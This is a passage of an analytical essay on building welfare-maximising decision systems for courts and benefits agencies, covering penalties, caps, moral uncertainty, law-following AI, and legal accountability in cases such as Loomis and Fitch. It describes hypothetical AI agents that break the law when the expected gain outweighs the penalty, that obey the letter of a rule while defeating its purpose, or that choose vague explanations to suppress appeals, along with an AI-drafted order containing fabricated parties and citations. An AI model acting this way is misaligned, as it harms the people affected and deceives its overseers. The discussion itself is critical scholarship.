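Giving rights violations infinite weight fails because every trial carries some risk of a false conviction, so every trial would score minus infinity and the system could not rank them. Engineers could instead program the system to minimise violations first and consider welfare only to break ties. But if murders by rioters count as violations, the system would frame an innocent man to prevent them. Nozick rejected this approach, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". To copy a side constraint, the system has to count only the violations that it commits itself.

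A finite penalty may suit people who think that rights should give way in a catastrophe. They still have to choose the size of the penalty, λ, and Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, point out that such weights are hard to choose without knowing how large the trade-off will be. A weight of 500 may look cautious, but a forecast of 2,000 deaths would outweigh it. Whoever produces the forecasts can also overcome the penalty by exaggerating the danger.

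### A limit and its hidden price

A stricter design maximises welfare while keeping the false-conviction rate (the share of innocent defendants whom the court convicts) at or below a cap. Suppose, for simplicity, that convicting a guilty person always does the same amount of good. The court has 850 defendants, 100 of them innocent.

| Probability of guilt | Defendants | Innocent | Guilty | Guilty people freed for each innocent person spared |
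|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 10 | 490 | 49 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 9 |
| 70% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |

With a cap of 20 per cent, the court can convict up to 20 innocent people. It convicts everyone in the top row and half the people in the next. Raising the cap to 21 per cent would let it convict ten more people, nine of them guilty. At a cap of 20 per cent, then, one false conviction counts as much as nine false acquittals. Economists call this ratio the cap's shadow price. It is 49 at a cap of 5 per cent and 2.3 at 40 per cent.

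A penalty fixes how many correct convictions a court will give up to avoid one false conviction, and lets the number of false convictions vary, whereas a cap fixes the limit on false convictions and lets the trade-off vary. Welfarists can fairly ask why a court should give up 49 correct convictions to spare an innocent person in one town and only nine in another, just because the police in the first town bring weaker cases. Defenders of rights can answer that respecting a limit may mean giving up a benefit, without it following that a larger benefit would justify breaking the limit. Someone who refuses $10,000 to betray a friend has given up $10,000, but she would not necessarily do it for $20,000.

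The cap has a worse fault from their point of view, because it works as a quota. The court sends 100 of the 200 people in the second row to prison and frees the other 100 on equally strong evidence, depending on whose cases it hears before it reaches its limit. Setting the limit on each case avoids this. A rule that nobody may be convicted on a probability of guilt below 95 per cent is a standard of proof that no gain in welfare can lower.

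Courts also cannot observe the true rate at which innocent defendants are convicted, so a system would have to cap an estimate, and optimising can make that estimate less accurate. Suppose two policies each convict 5 per cent of innocent defendants. One keeps DNA samples, which later expose four-fifths of the mistakes. The other destroys them, and only a fifth of the mistakes come to light. The measured rates are therefore 4 per cent and 1 per cent. If the measured rate is capped at 2 per cent, the system has to choose the policy that destroys the samples.

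A cap of zero sounds most like a right not to be convicted if innocent, but it would require the court to acquit all 850 defendants, because every row of the table includes innocent people. A ban on convicting anyone who is probably innocent is more workable. It would stop the sheriff and still allow trials, much as Dworkin forbids framing people but accepts some honest mistakes. The state would need another rule to limit those mistakes.

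### When fairer software leaves everyone worse off

Limits can also backfire when they restrict the wrong thing. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied software that decides who gets a benefit, such as a loan. The software minimises an error score, called training loss, while keeping a measure of the disparity between two groups below a limit. Hu and Chen proved that tightening the limit can raise the training loss and give both groups fewer good outcomes.

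Suppose that bail software releases 80 of 100 defendants in one group and 60 of 100 in another, and a court orders that the gap be halved. The software applies one formula to everybody, so it can narrow the gap only by changing the weight on some factor, such as employment, which affects people in both groups. The formula that makes the fewest mistakes under the new limit might release 65 and 55, which halves the gap but leaves both groups worse off.

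Hu and Chen found cases in a standard dataset where a stricter fairness limit left both women and men worse off. This is a practical example of Kaplow and Shavell's abstract argument that valuing fairness apart from welfare sometimes means choosing what is worse for everyone. Hu and Chen also showed that tightening the limit slightly can raise the training loss without changing anyone's outcome.

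Welfarists can reply that engineers should drop such limits and argue openly about how much each person's welfare should count. Hu and Chen show how to work out the weights that a set of decisions implies. If a loan would raise a rich applicant's welfare by 2 units and a poor applicant's by 8, a lender that treats the two loans as equally worthwhile is in effect counting the rich applicant's welfare four times as heavily.

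Defenders of rights can reply that nobody has a right to a particular statistical gap. A person's right not to go to prison on weak evidence still makes sense even if a measure of disparity is absurd. Hu and Chen themselves accept that there are reasons to limit inequality that a utilitarian calculation leaves out. They also assume that a favourable decision always benefits the person who gets it, which is not true of a loan they cannot repay. These are good answers, but they leave engineers without limits on statistical gaps, their most convenient way of writing equality into software.

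Hertweck and colleagues conclude more moderately that fairness criteria can harm disadvantaged groups unless someone checks their effect on people's lives. Under their method, the people involved openly decide questions such as what counts as a benefit, which groups to compare, and whether to aim for equality or for the best result for the worst-off group. By the worst-off standard, the stricter bail rule is less fair, because releases in the second group fall from 60 to 55. The method then discards any decision rule that is both less fair and less useful to the decision-maker than another, and people choose from the rest. They can therefore see how much usefulness they would give up for more fairness before they choose. They may still decide that the loss is too great, so the method does not protect a right that is supposed to hold however large the loss.

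### Weights from moral uncertainty

An official may be unsure whether rights can ever be outweighed. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, suggests handling this doubt by maximising expected choiceworthiness, which treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. For each option, the official takes its value according to each moral theory, multiplies it by the probability that the theory is true, and adds up the results.

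Thomsen imagines a judge who thinks consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, is 55 per cent likely to be true, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rights, is 45 per cent likely. She must choose between two sentences. Sentence 1 is very slightly better than Sentence 2 according to consequentialism, but horrendous according to deontology. The values below are invented.

| Theory | Probability | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
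|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 55% | 10 | 9 |
| Deontology | 45% | −1,000 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −444.5 | 4.95 |

If she followed the theory she thinks more likely, she would choose Sentence 1. With this method she chooses Sentence 2, so rights get some protection even from a judge who doubts that they exist. But that protection is a finite penalty, so she would choose Sentence 1 if its advantage under consequentialism were more than about 818 instead of 1. Putting minus infinity in the table would prevent that, but then any theory with an absolute ban would determine the decision, however unlikely it was. A judge who gave a 1 per cent chance to the view that all punishment is absolutely wrong could never punish anyone.

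The two theories also need a common scale. As with the averages of C and A, the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Thomsen presents the method as promising but unproven and acknowledges that it faces serious theoretical challenges.

Prison terms make the calculation look easier, since days are a natural unit. Suppose three theories, with probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 per cent, recommend 30, 180 and 135 days. Thomsen's weighted average is about 101 days. This average is the best answer only if the badness of an error grows with the square of its size, so that being 20 days out is four times as bad as being 10 days out, and not in direct proportion to its size, as Thomsen says. Other assumptions give very different sentences, and Thomsen himself warns that many theories regard excessive punishment as much worse than leniency.

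| How the badness of an error grows | Best sentence |
|---|---|
| With the square of the number of days | 101 days |
| In proportion to the number of days | 135 days |
| In proportion, but each day too many is twice as bad as each day too few | 30 days |

The probabilities and the recommended sentences are the same in every row. A committee could therefore agree on how likely each theory is and still disagree about whether a man should serve one month or more than four.

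### Permissible but better not tried

Thomsen thinks a computer program would do this kind of weighing better than judges. His program would set sentences only after a conviction. Prosecutors would still choose the charge, and judges would still decide matters such as whether there were mitigating circumstances. He argues that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence, and that a well-designed program would come closer than people, who are bad at weighing many factors at once. Programmers would have to write the rules based on theories of punishment, because a program trained on past cases would copy the excessive sentences he believes courts have imposed.

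Thomsen answers the usual complaints by comparing the program with a judge who applies the same theory. The program needs no more private information than the judge does, and the state can publish its code. If the theory is complicated or burdens some groups more than others, that is true whoever applies it. He is right that a judge's reasoning is often harder to inspect than published code. But a defendant can give a judge a reason for mercy that the theory's inventors never considered, and the program may have no way to take it into account.

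Thomsen's own objection is political. He argues that in some countries, politicians who appeal to poorly informed public anger have made sentences harsher for decades, while judges have used their discretion to soften the effect. The same politicians would influence the design of the program, and judges could no longer soften its sentences. Thomsen compares society to a professor who ought to agree to review a paper and do it on time, but knows she would finish it late. He concludes that we may be "obligated to not even try".

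This prediction about politics will be more accurate in some countries than in others. It also depends on judges quietly resisting laws that elected legislatures have passed, which should trouble anyone who thinks voters are entitled to set the penalties. Thomsen could reply that voters who knew more about actual sentences would want milder ones, but that is Brennan's argument for correcting the electorate's opinions.

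### Legal duties as design requirements

A British police tool gives some support to Thomsen's worry about who sets the weights. Durham Constabulary used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, to help decide which arrested people could join a rehabilitation scheme called Checkpoint. Those who met its conditions for four months avoided prosecution and a criminal record. HART used 34 predictors to rate each person's risk of offending over the next two years as low, moderate or high, and only those rated moderate were eligible. Its developers built it on the principle that mistaking a dangerous person for a harmless one is worse than the reverse.

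Yeung and Harkens argue that this violated the presumption of innocence, since no court had convicted these people of the offence for which the police had arrested them. Their inference from "innocent" to "harmless" is doubtful, because the presumption concerns what someone has done, not what they will do. But they also found a plainer fault, which is that confusing a low-risk person with a high-risk one made no difference to eligibility, because neither could join Checkpoint. The developers had therefore built in a controversial moral judgement that did not serve the scheme's purpose.

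Yeung and Harkens want constitutional principles to be compulsory requirements at each stage of building such a tool:

- Data: British officials may consider only what is legally relevant to a decision. An arrest does not prove a crime, so predicted rearrest alone cannot justify holding someone before trial.
- Errors: the balance between the two kinds of mistake must reflect the rights of the person affected.
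- Testing: accuracy is not enough if the tool leads officials to act unlawfully.
- Display: officers need to know what a score means and how the system produced it, so that they can give reasons and the person can challenge them.

Lawyers would work with the developers throughout, and if they could not show that the tool complied with the law, the authority would not use it. This approach would have exposed the problem with HART's weights before the police started using it, but it is less helpful in choosing better ones. The principle that wrongly labelling someone dangerous is the more serious mistake does not settle whether it is twice or ten times as serious. Yeung and Harkens insist that legal assessment cannot be "reduced to purely mathematical terms", yet the software still needs a number, which someone has to choose and defend.

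### Optimising inside the law

Yeung and Harkens rely on people to translate legal duties into software. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI systems can increasingly read and apply the law themselves. They propose that AI agents able to do any computer-based work as well as a human expert should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this seems likely to benefit their users.

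Suppose a benefits agency could save $1 million by stopping payments without hearings. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a court will find out and order it to pay $5 million, the expected penalty is $500,000. An AI "henchman" that weighs this penalty against the saving would stop the payments, while a law-following agent would refuse. Larger penalties might change the henchman's calculation, but immunity rules often protect governments and their officials from liability. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, and that anyone who wants to use an agent there should first have to show that it follows the law.

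This design lets a legislature set aims and procedures and leaves the system to find the best lawful means. O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that democratically enacted laws are more legitimate than values chosen in some other way. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) bases the proposal on the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for others must still obey the law themselves.

In the discussion of O'Keefe's early post *Law-Following AI 1*, a critic objected that if a law is always a good idea, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. The opposing view was that most people would rather live among agents that obey the law than among agents that only pursue their objectives. This repeats the argument over whether Hare's archangel would need rules, and the same replies apply.

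The proposal covers only some laws. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm. They are also open to letting agents take some legal risks. If an agent may act when there is a 5 per cent chance that the action is illegal, about 50,000 of every million such actions will be illegal. If the permitted risk rises with the expected benefit, the agent is again weighing violations against welfare.

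Laws written for people may also fit machines badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that many legal rules depend on human ideas such as intent, and that actions which are harmless when people take them can do damage at a machine's speed and scale. An AI agent can follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. For example, if a benefits agency may lawfully send notices by post or to an online account, an agent trying to save the agency money might choose whichever method gets fewer replies.

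A law-following agent protects people only as far as the law does. It should have refused to run Robodebt, which was unlawful. But Dutch judges had approved the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits, so the same agent would probably have sent parents the ruinous bills. Research on such agents is at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed the idea in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls legal alignment an emerging field.

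### Which design would satisfy whom?

| Design | Welfarists | Defenders of rights | Rule-based welfarists | Democratic proceduralists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Accept it if the weight reflects real harm | Reject it, because a large benefit wins | Distrust a fresh calculation in every case | Ask who chose the weight |
| Hard limit | Object to the hidden price | Accept a ban on framing, but not a quota | Accept it if it works well over time | Accept it if the legislature set it |
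| Moral uncertainty | Accept it only if they doubt their own view | Reject it unless the ban is absolute | Distrust a fresh calculation in every case | Ask whose probabilities these are |
| Optimising inside the law | Object when the law blocks a better result | Accept it if the law protects rights | Accept it if the laws work well | Accept it |

Letting the system optimise only within the law comes closest to a position all sides could accept, especially if the law also forbids convicting anyone without strong evidence of guilt. Welfarists lose the most under this arrangement, but they can try to persuade the legislature to change the law, as proceduralists would also advise.

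None of the four designs guarantees that anyone will listen to the defendant. An engineer could add 100 points to the total for every hearing, or make hearings compulsory. But if the system predicts from the file that nothing the defendant says will change the verdict, it can satisfy either rule by holding the hearing, and then convict him anyway. A real hearing needs a decision-maker whom the defendant could persuade, even of the claim that the system is pursuing the wrong aim. The system cannot give that claim its proper value, because it values everything by the objective that the defendant is disputing.

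This limit applies to systems with fixed objectives, not to machines in general. For example, the language models that reversed their answers on abortion in response to simple objections changed them too easily, if anything.

It is hard to score an explanation for honesty. Suppose that 30 per cent of claimants appeal after a frank explanation and 10 per cent after a vague, soothing one. A system that counts the cost of appeals will choose the vague one. Engineers could penalise vagueness, but a clear and convincing explanation may still leave out the reason that decided the case. Duff argues that a court owes the defendant its actual reasons. A system can record how it reached a decision and pass disputed cases to an official, who can reverse the decision and must then answer the claimant.

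## Can courts and citizens hold machine-made decisions to account?

A claimant who can take a disputed decision to an official has a form of appeal. To hold machine-made decisions to account, people also need notice that the state used a machine, reasons for the result, a person who must answer for it, and an outside audit of the system's objective.

Suppose a court has now convicted the burglar, and the law allows a sentence of one to five years. A system whose workings nobody can follow predicts that four years would produce the most welfare overall, and the judge imposes that sentence.

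The court can easily give the burglar notice, but giving him reasons is harder. Experts who changed one detail of his file at a time might find that he would have got only two years if the local newspaper had not covered his trial, because a harsh sentence deters more people when they read about it. That explanation would be honest, but he could not rebut it by proving anything about himself or the burglary.

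A judge who relies on an AI system to set a four-year sentence remains responsible for it because she signed the order. She can show that the law allowed four years, but she can't explain why three would have been too few. An appeal court would normally ask whether she misread the law or went outside the permitted range, and four years is within it. If the appeal judges consulted the same system, they would get the same answer.

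Audits work better than other checks when a system is opaque, because auditors can study what it does without understanding how it works. An audit of 10,000 prison sentences might find that press coverage added 14 months on average, a pattern that no single defendant could see. But auditors could not call this a fault unless a rule limited which factors the system may consider.

### Citron's technological due process

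The law professor Danielle Citron saw several of these problems in much simpler software. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), she described a Colorado benefits system that programmers had given more than 900 incorrect rules. Under one of them, the system denied public health insurance to women with breast cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in the law.

American agencies that make a general rule usually have to publish it and invite comments. When they decide one person's case, they owe that person notice and often a hearing. Citron argued that automation bypasses both safeguards. A programmer who mistranslates the law into code has in effect made a new, unpublished general rule, which the software then applies to thousands of people as if it were only processing their cases.

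Her remedies include an audit trail that records every rule the software applied to a person. Officials who hold hearings would have to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer, and would learn about people's tendency to trust computers too much. Agencies would publish their code, test it on sample cases, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

An audit trail works well for software made of written rules, but less well for a model that multiplies hundreds of facts by learned weights, because the model's record would contain no rule for a lawyer to compare with the statute. The testing that Citron demands does not depend on finding such a rule.

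Expense is another objection, since American courts weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit under *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Suppose an expert would charge $30,000 to examine the code, and a claimant has $5,000 at stake. A court looking only at her case would not order the examination. But if the same fault affects 2,000 claimants, the examination costs $15 per claimant. The objection is therefore strongest when courts hear claims one at a time, as they do in most appeals.

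### Is there a right to a human decision?

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's expert on judges, holds that a fair trial requires access to a human judge. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people have any such general right. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers possible grounds for one, such as accuracy, the chance to take part and the need for an explanation. He finds none strong enough, because people also make mistakes, the reasons they give may not be their real ones, and officials already decide many cases without meeting the person concerned.

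Human review can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. An official checks them all, corrects 30 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly reverses 38 of the 950 correct decisions, which leaves 58 mistakes. Now suppose only 200 claimants ask for a review, including 40 of the 50 whose claims the machine got wrong. At the same rates, the official corrects 24 mistakes and adds about six, which leaves 32. So a right to ask for human review can leave fewer mistakes than either the machine alone or compulsory review. This depends on claimants knowing enough to judge whether to ask, so they need notice of the decision and the reasons for it.

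Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. In statistics, a forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs, so that about 30 per cent of the people rated at 30 per cent go on to do what was predicted. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality as well.

The narrower meaning would not help the burglar, because he objects to newspaper readers' reactions affecting his sentence at all, and the system's forecasts of those reactions could be perfectly calibrated. Huq's broader meaning could cover his complaint, but someone would first have to decide how much due process and equality count, which can't be determined by calibration.

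### Judges who live under the law they apply

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A judge who sends a man to prison for burglary could one day stand trial for burglary herself, but a machine cannot go to prison. They would object to a machine judge even if it reached better verdicts, because they think that citizens who govern one another as equals must be able to change places.

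But judges often decide cases under laws that will almost certainly never apply to them. Judges who are citizens decide deportation cases, and few judges will ever claim food assistance. Defenders of role reversal could say that these cases are troubling for this reason. They could also say that a judge only has to belong to the community that lives under the law, but nearly any judge would meet that requirement, so it would protect defendants less.

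The role-reversal argument concerns the standing of the person who judges, not the quality of the result. A welfarist would ask what good a judge's own exposure to the law does. If it makes judges more careful, researchers could measure the effect, and a machine might turn out to be more careful still. This reply does not address standing. But because the argument is about who judges, role reversal also gives no protection against a human judge who chooses sentences to maximise total welfare.

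It also does not settle what to do about a judge who lives under the law but copies a machine's answer instead of judging the case herself.

### Three American cases

The main issue in *State v. Loomis* (2016) was how far a judge may rely on a machine. Eric Loomis was convicted of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge referred to his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years' supervision. The company that sold COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret.

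Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, that he was entitled to a sentence based on him as an individual, and that the tool should not have used his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could see his scores and check the answers he had given, and that ignoring sex would make the predictions worse for both men and women. It also required that courts receive a written warning about the tool's limits with the scores.

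The court accepted that a score would raise due process problems if it were "the determinative factor" in a sentence, but found that Loomis's score was not. It therefore did not have to rule on a sentence that depended on a secret score. It also did not decide whether using sex in this way violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, since Loomis had not made that claim.

The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Such statements are hard to check, because judges' stated reasons can leave out what influenced them, as they did in the war-crimes experiment.

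In *Phillips v. Parlade*, which a federal trial court in Nevada decided on 12 August 2026, T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, a state judge who had ruled in his case, alleging that she had relied entirely on AI to decide it, "without any discretionary human thought". He argued that this was not a judicial act, so she should lose the immunity that protects judges from being sued over their rulings.

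Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. In the passage Reason reprints, she held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, that the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and that Phillips had cited no authority for the claim that Parlade had acted without jurisdiction. Parlade was therefore immune even if everything Phillips alleged was true.

The court did not find that she had used AI. Berman (2026) points out in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Navarro also did not decide whether a ruling made entirely by a machine would be lawful. Eugene Volokh, writing in Reason, notes that litigants can still raise that objection in a state appeal or a disciplinary complaint. The decision closes one route to holding a judge responsible, but it is a trial court's ruling and does not bind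 other courts.

Judicial immunity can fit machine-made decisions poorly. Judges have immunity partly so that they can decide cases without fearing lawsuits from the losing side. A judge who left the whole decision to a machine would have exercised no judgement for the immunity to protect.

*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, decided by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit on 22 October 2026, is the only one of the three cases in which the litigants got a tainted decision undone. Teachers, students and others had challenged a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. In July 2025 District Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), his order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the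 case, quoted phrases that do not appear in the law, and relied on statements from four people who may not exist.

The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version carrying the original date, called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to restore the original to the public record. The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

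Judge Wingate did not explain until October 2025, after a senator had asked about the order, that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which his office had filed by mistake. Under his new procedure, quoted in Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025), a second clerk reviews every draft and staff attach printed copies of the cases cited.

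The appeals court cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued in August 2025 and sent the case to a different judge. Its reasons were that he had got the law wrong, and that an observer might doubt his impartiality because he had relied on fabrications and then defended the result. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the court wrote that he, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda".

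The ruling is narrower than the National Law Review article's conclusion that nobody in law should use generative AI. Most of the court's reasons would apply equally if a careless clerk had made everything up without AI. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether Mississippi's law is constitutional. The ruling also seems to leave open whether a judge may let AI draft an order in which every citation is real.

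*Fitch* shows that an appeal can catch a decision that departs from the law, whether a person or a machine wrote it. But invented plaintiffs are easy to notice. If the draft had cited real cases accurately and slightly favoured whichever reading did the most good, the state's lawyers would have had much less to point to. An appeal also depends on the record, and the appeals court called itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later filing.

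### The rules in Europe

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act usually classifies a police tool that combines a profile with other information as "high-risk" rather than banning it.

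The high-risk category also includes systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems that assess claims for public benefits. Developers must manage these systems' risks to fundamental rights, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee and override them. Authorities that use such systems must generally tell the people affected.

Most of these duties were meant to start in August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts, policing and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Defendants in Europe therefore could not rely on them at the end of 2026.

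Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

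In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign whatever the computer produces. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at how much influence the score had in practice, whereas the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* asked whether the judge had other grounds for his sentence. The European approach is a better test of who decided, although it is harder to apply. In 2025 the same court added that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough.

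The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure people can get enough information to contest decisions made or substantially informed by AI, and can complain to a competent authority. They must also protect judicial independence and access to justice. Each state can choose how to meet these obligations, so a defendant's protection will depend mostly on national law.

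### India's draft rules for courts

India's proposals are the most detailed of these for courts. On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India's AI Committee published the draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) and invited comments. They were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). Once they are final, each High Court's chief justice will decide when they take effect for the courts below.

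The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the central rule, that no judicial outcome may come from "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026) lists uses that no authority could later permit. Courts could not use AI to score the risk that someone will flee or reoffend, to assess whether to grant bail, or to judge a witness's credibility. They also could not use unexplainable systems in matters affecting personal liberty. The rules would therefore forbid scores like the COMPAS scores in *Loomis* and the bail scores that judges in Wisconsin and Utah often disregarded.

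The draft provides for each of the other parts of accountability, at least in form:

- Courts must tell the parties when AI has materially assisted them.
- Judges may not blame a wrong decision on the software, as Financial Express' *Supreme Court's AI framework explained* (2026) reports.
- Anyone harmed by a prohibited use may apply to the court that used the system, according to LawStreet Journal (2026).
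- Courts must audit their systems every year and keep registers of tools and incidents, a requirement described in Business Standard's *SC releases draft rules for use of AI in courts* (2026).

The court that used the tool would decide whether its help was "material", and would also hear any complaint. If the judge thought the help too minor to mention, the litigant might never learn that the court had used the tool.

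### What may a system aim at?

These rules mostly govern who decides and what the state must disclose. The table compares this with what they provide about a system's objective.

| Text | Who decides | What people can learn | What the system may aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | That a system was used, and its role in the decision | No crime prediction from profiling alone; developers must record the objective |
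| GDPR, Article 22 and related rights | Not a machine alone, with exceptions | The logic of an automated decision | Nothing specific |
| Council of Europe treaty | Left largely to each state | Enough to contest the decision | Must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| India's draft | Judges | That AI materially assisted the court | No prediction of a person's conduct |

India's ban on predicting what parties and witnesses will do would rule out many of the forecasts that a welfare maximiser needs. The AI Act comes closest to regulating the objective itself, because a high-risk system's technical file must state "what the system is designed to optimise for". But that file is for regulators, and defendants have no general right to see it. The Act also does not specify which objectives are acceptable. A developer could give "total expected welfare" as the objective and would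 still only have to show that the remaining risk to fundamental rights was acceptable, which again requires someone to weigh rights against benefits.

Other law fills part of the gap. If a court convicted the burglar on weak evidence because prison would do him good, it would break the rule that guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, and an appeal court could overturn the conviction without any special law on AI. The gap matters most where the law leaves a choice open, such as what sentence to set within a range, whom to investigate or which cases to hear first.

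India's draft allows AI to help with the order in which courts hear cases. A system set to finish as many cases as possible would put short, simple ones first, so a man in jail awaiting a complicated trial would wait longer. A system set to minimise the time unconvicted people spend in jail would put his case first. Under either system, a judge would decide his case, and the court could disclose its use of the system in the same words.

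Legislatures could write rules about a system's objectives without understanding its model. In the burglar's case, a sentencing statute could list the purposes that a system may pursue and forbid it to consider anything else, including publicity. Yeung and Harkens similarly insist that officials use only legally relevant data. The auditors who found that defendants in the news received sentences 14 months longer could then compare that finding with the statute, and the burglar would have a ground of appeal.
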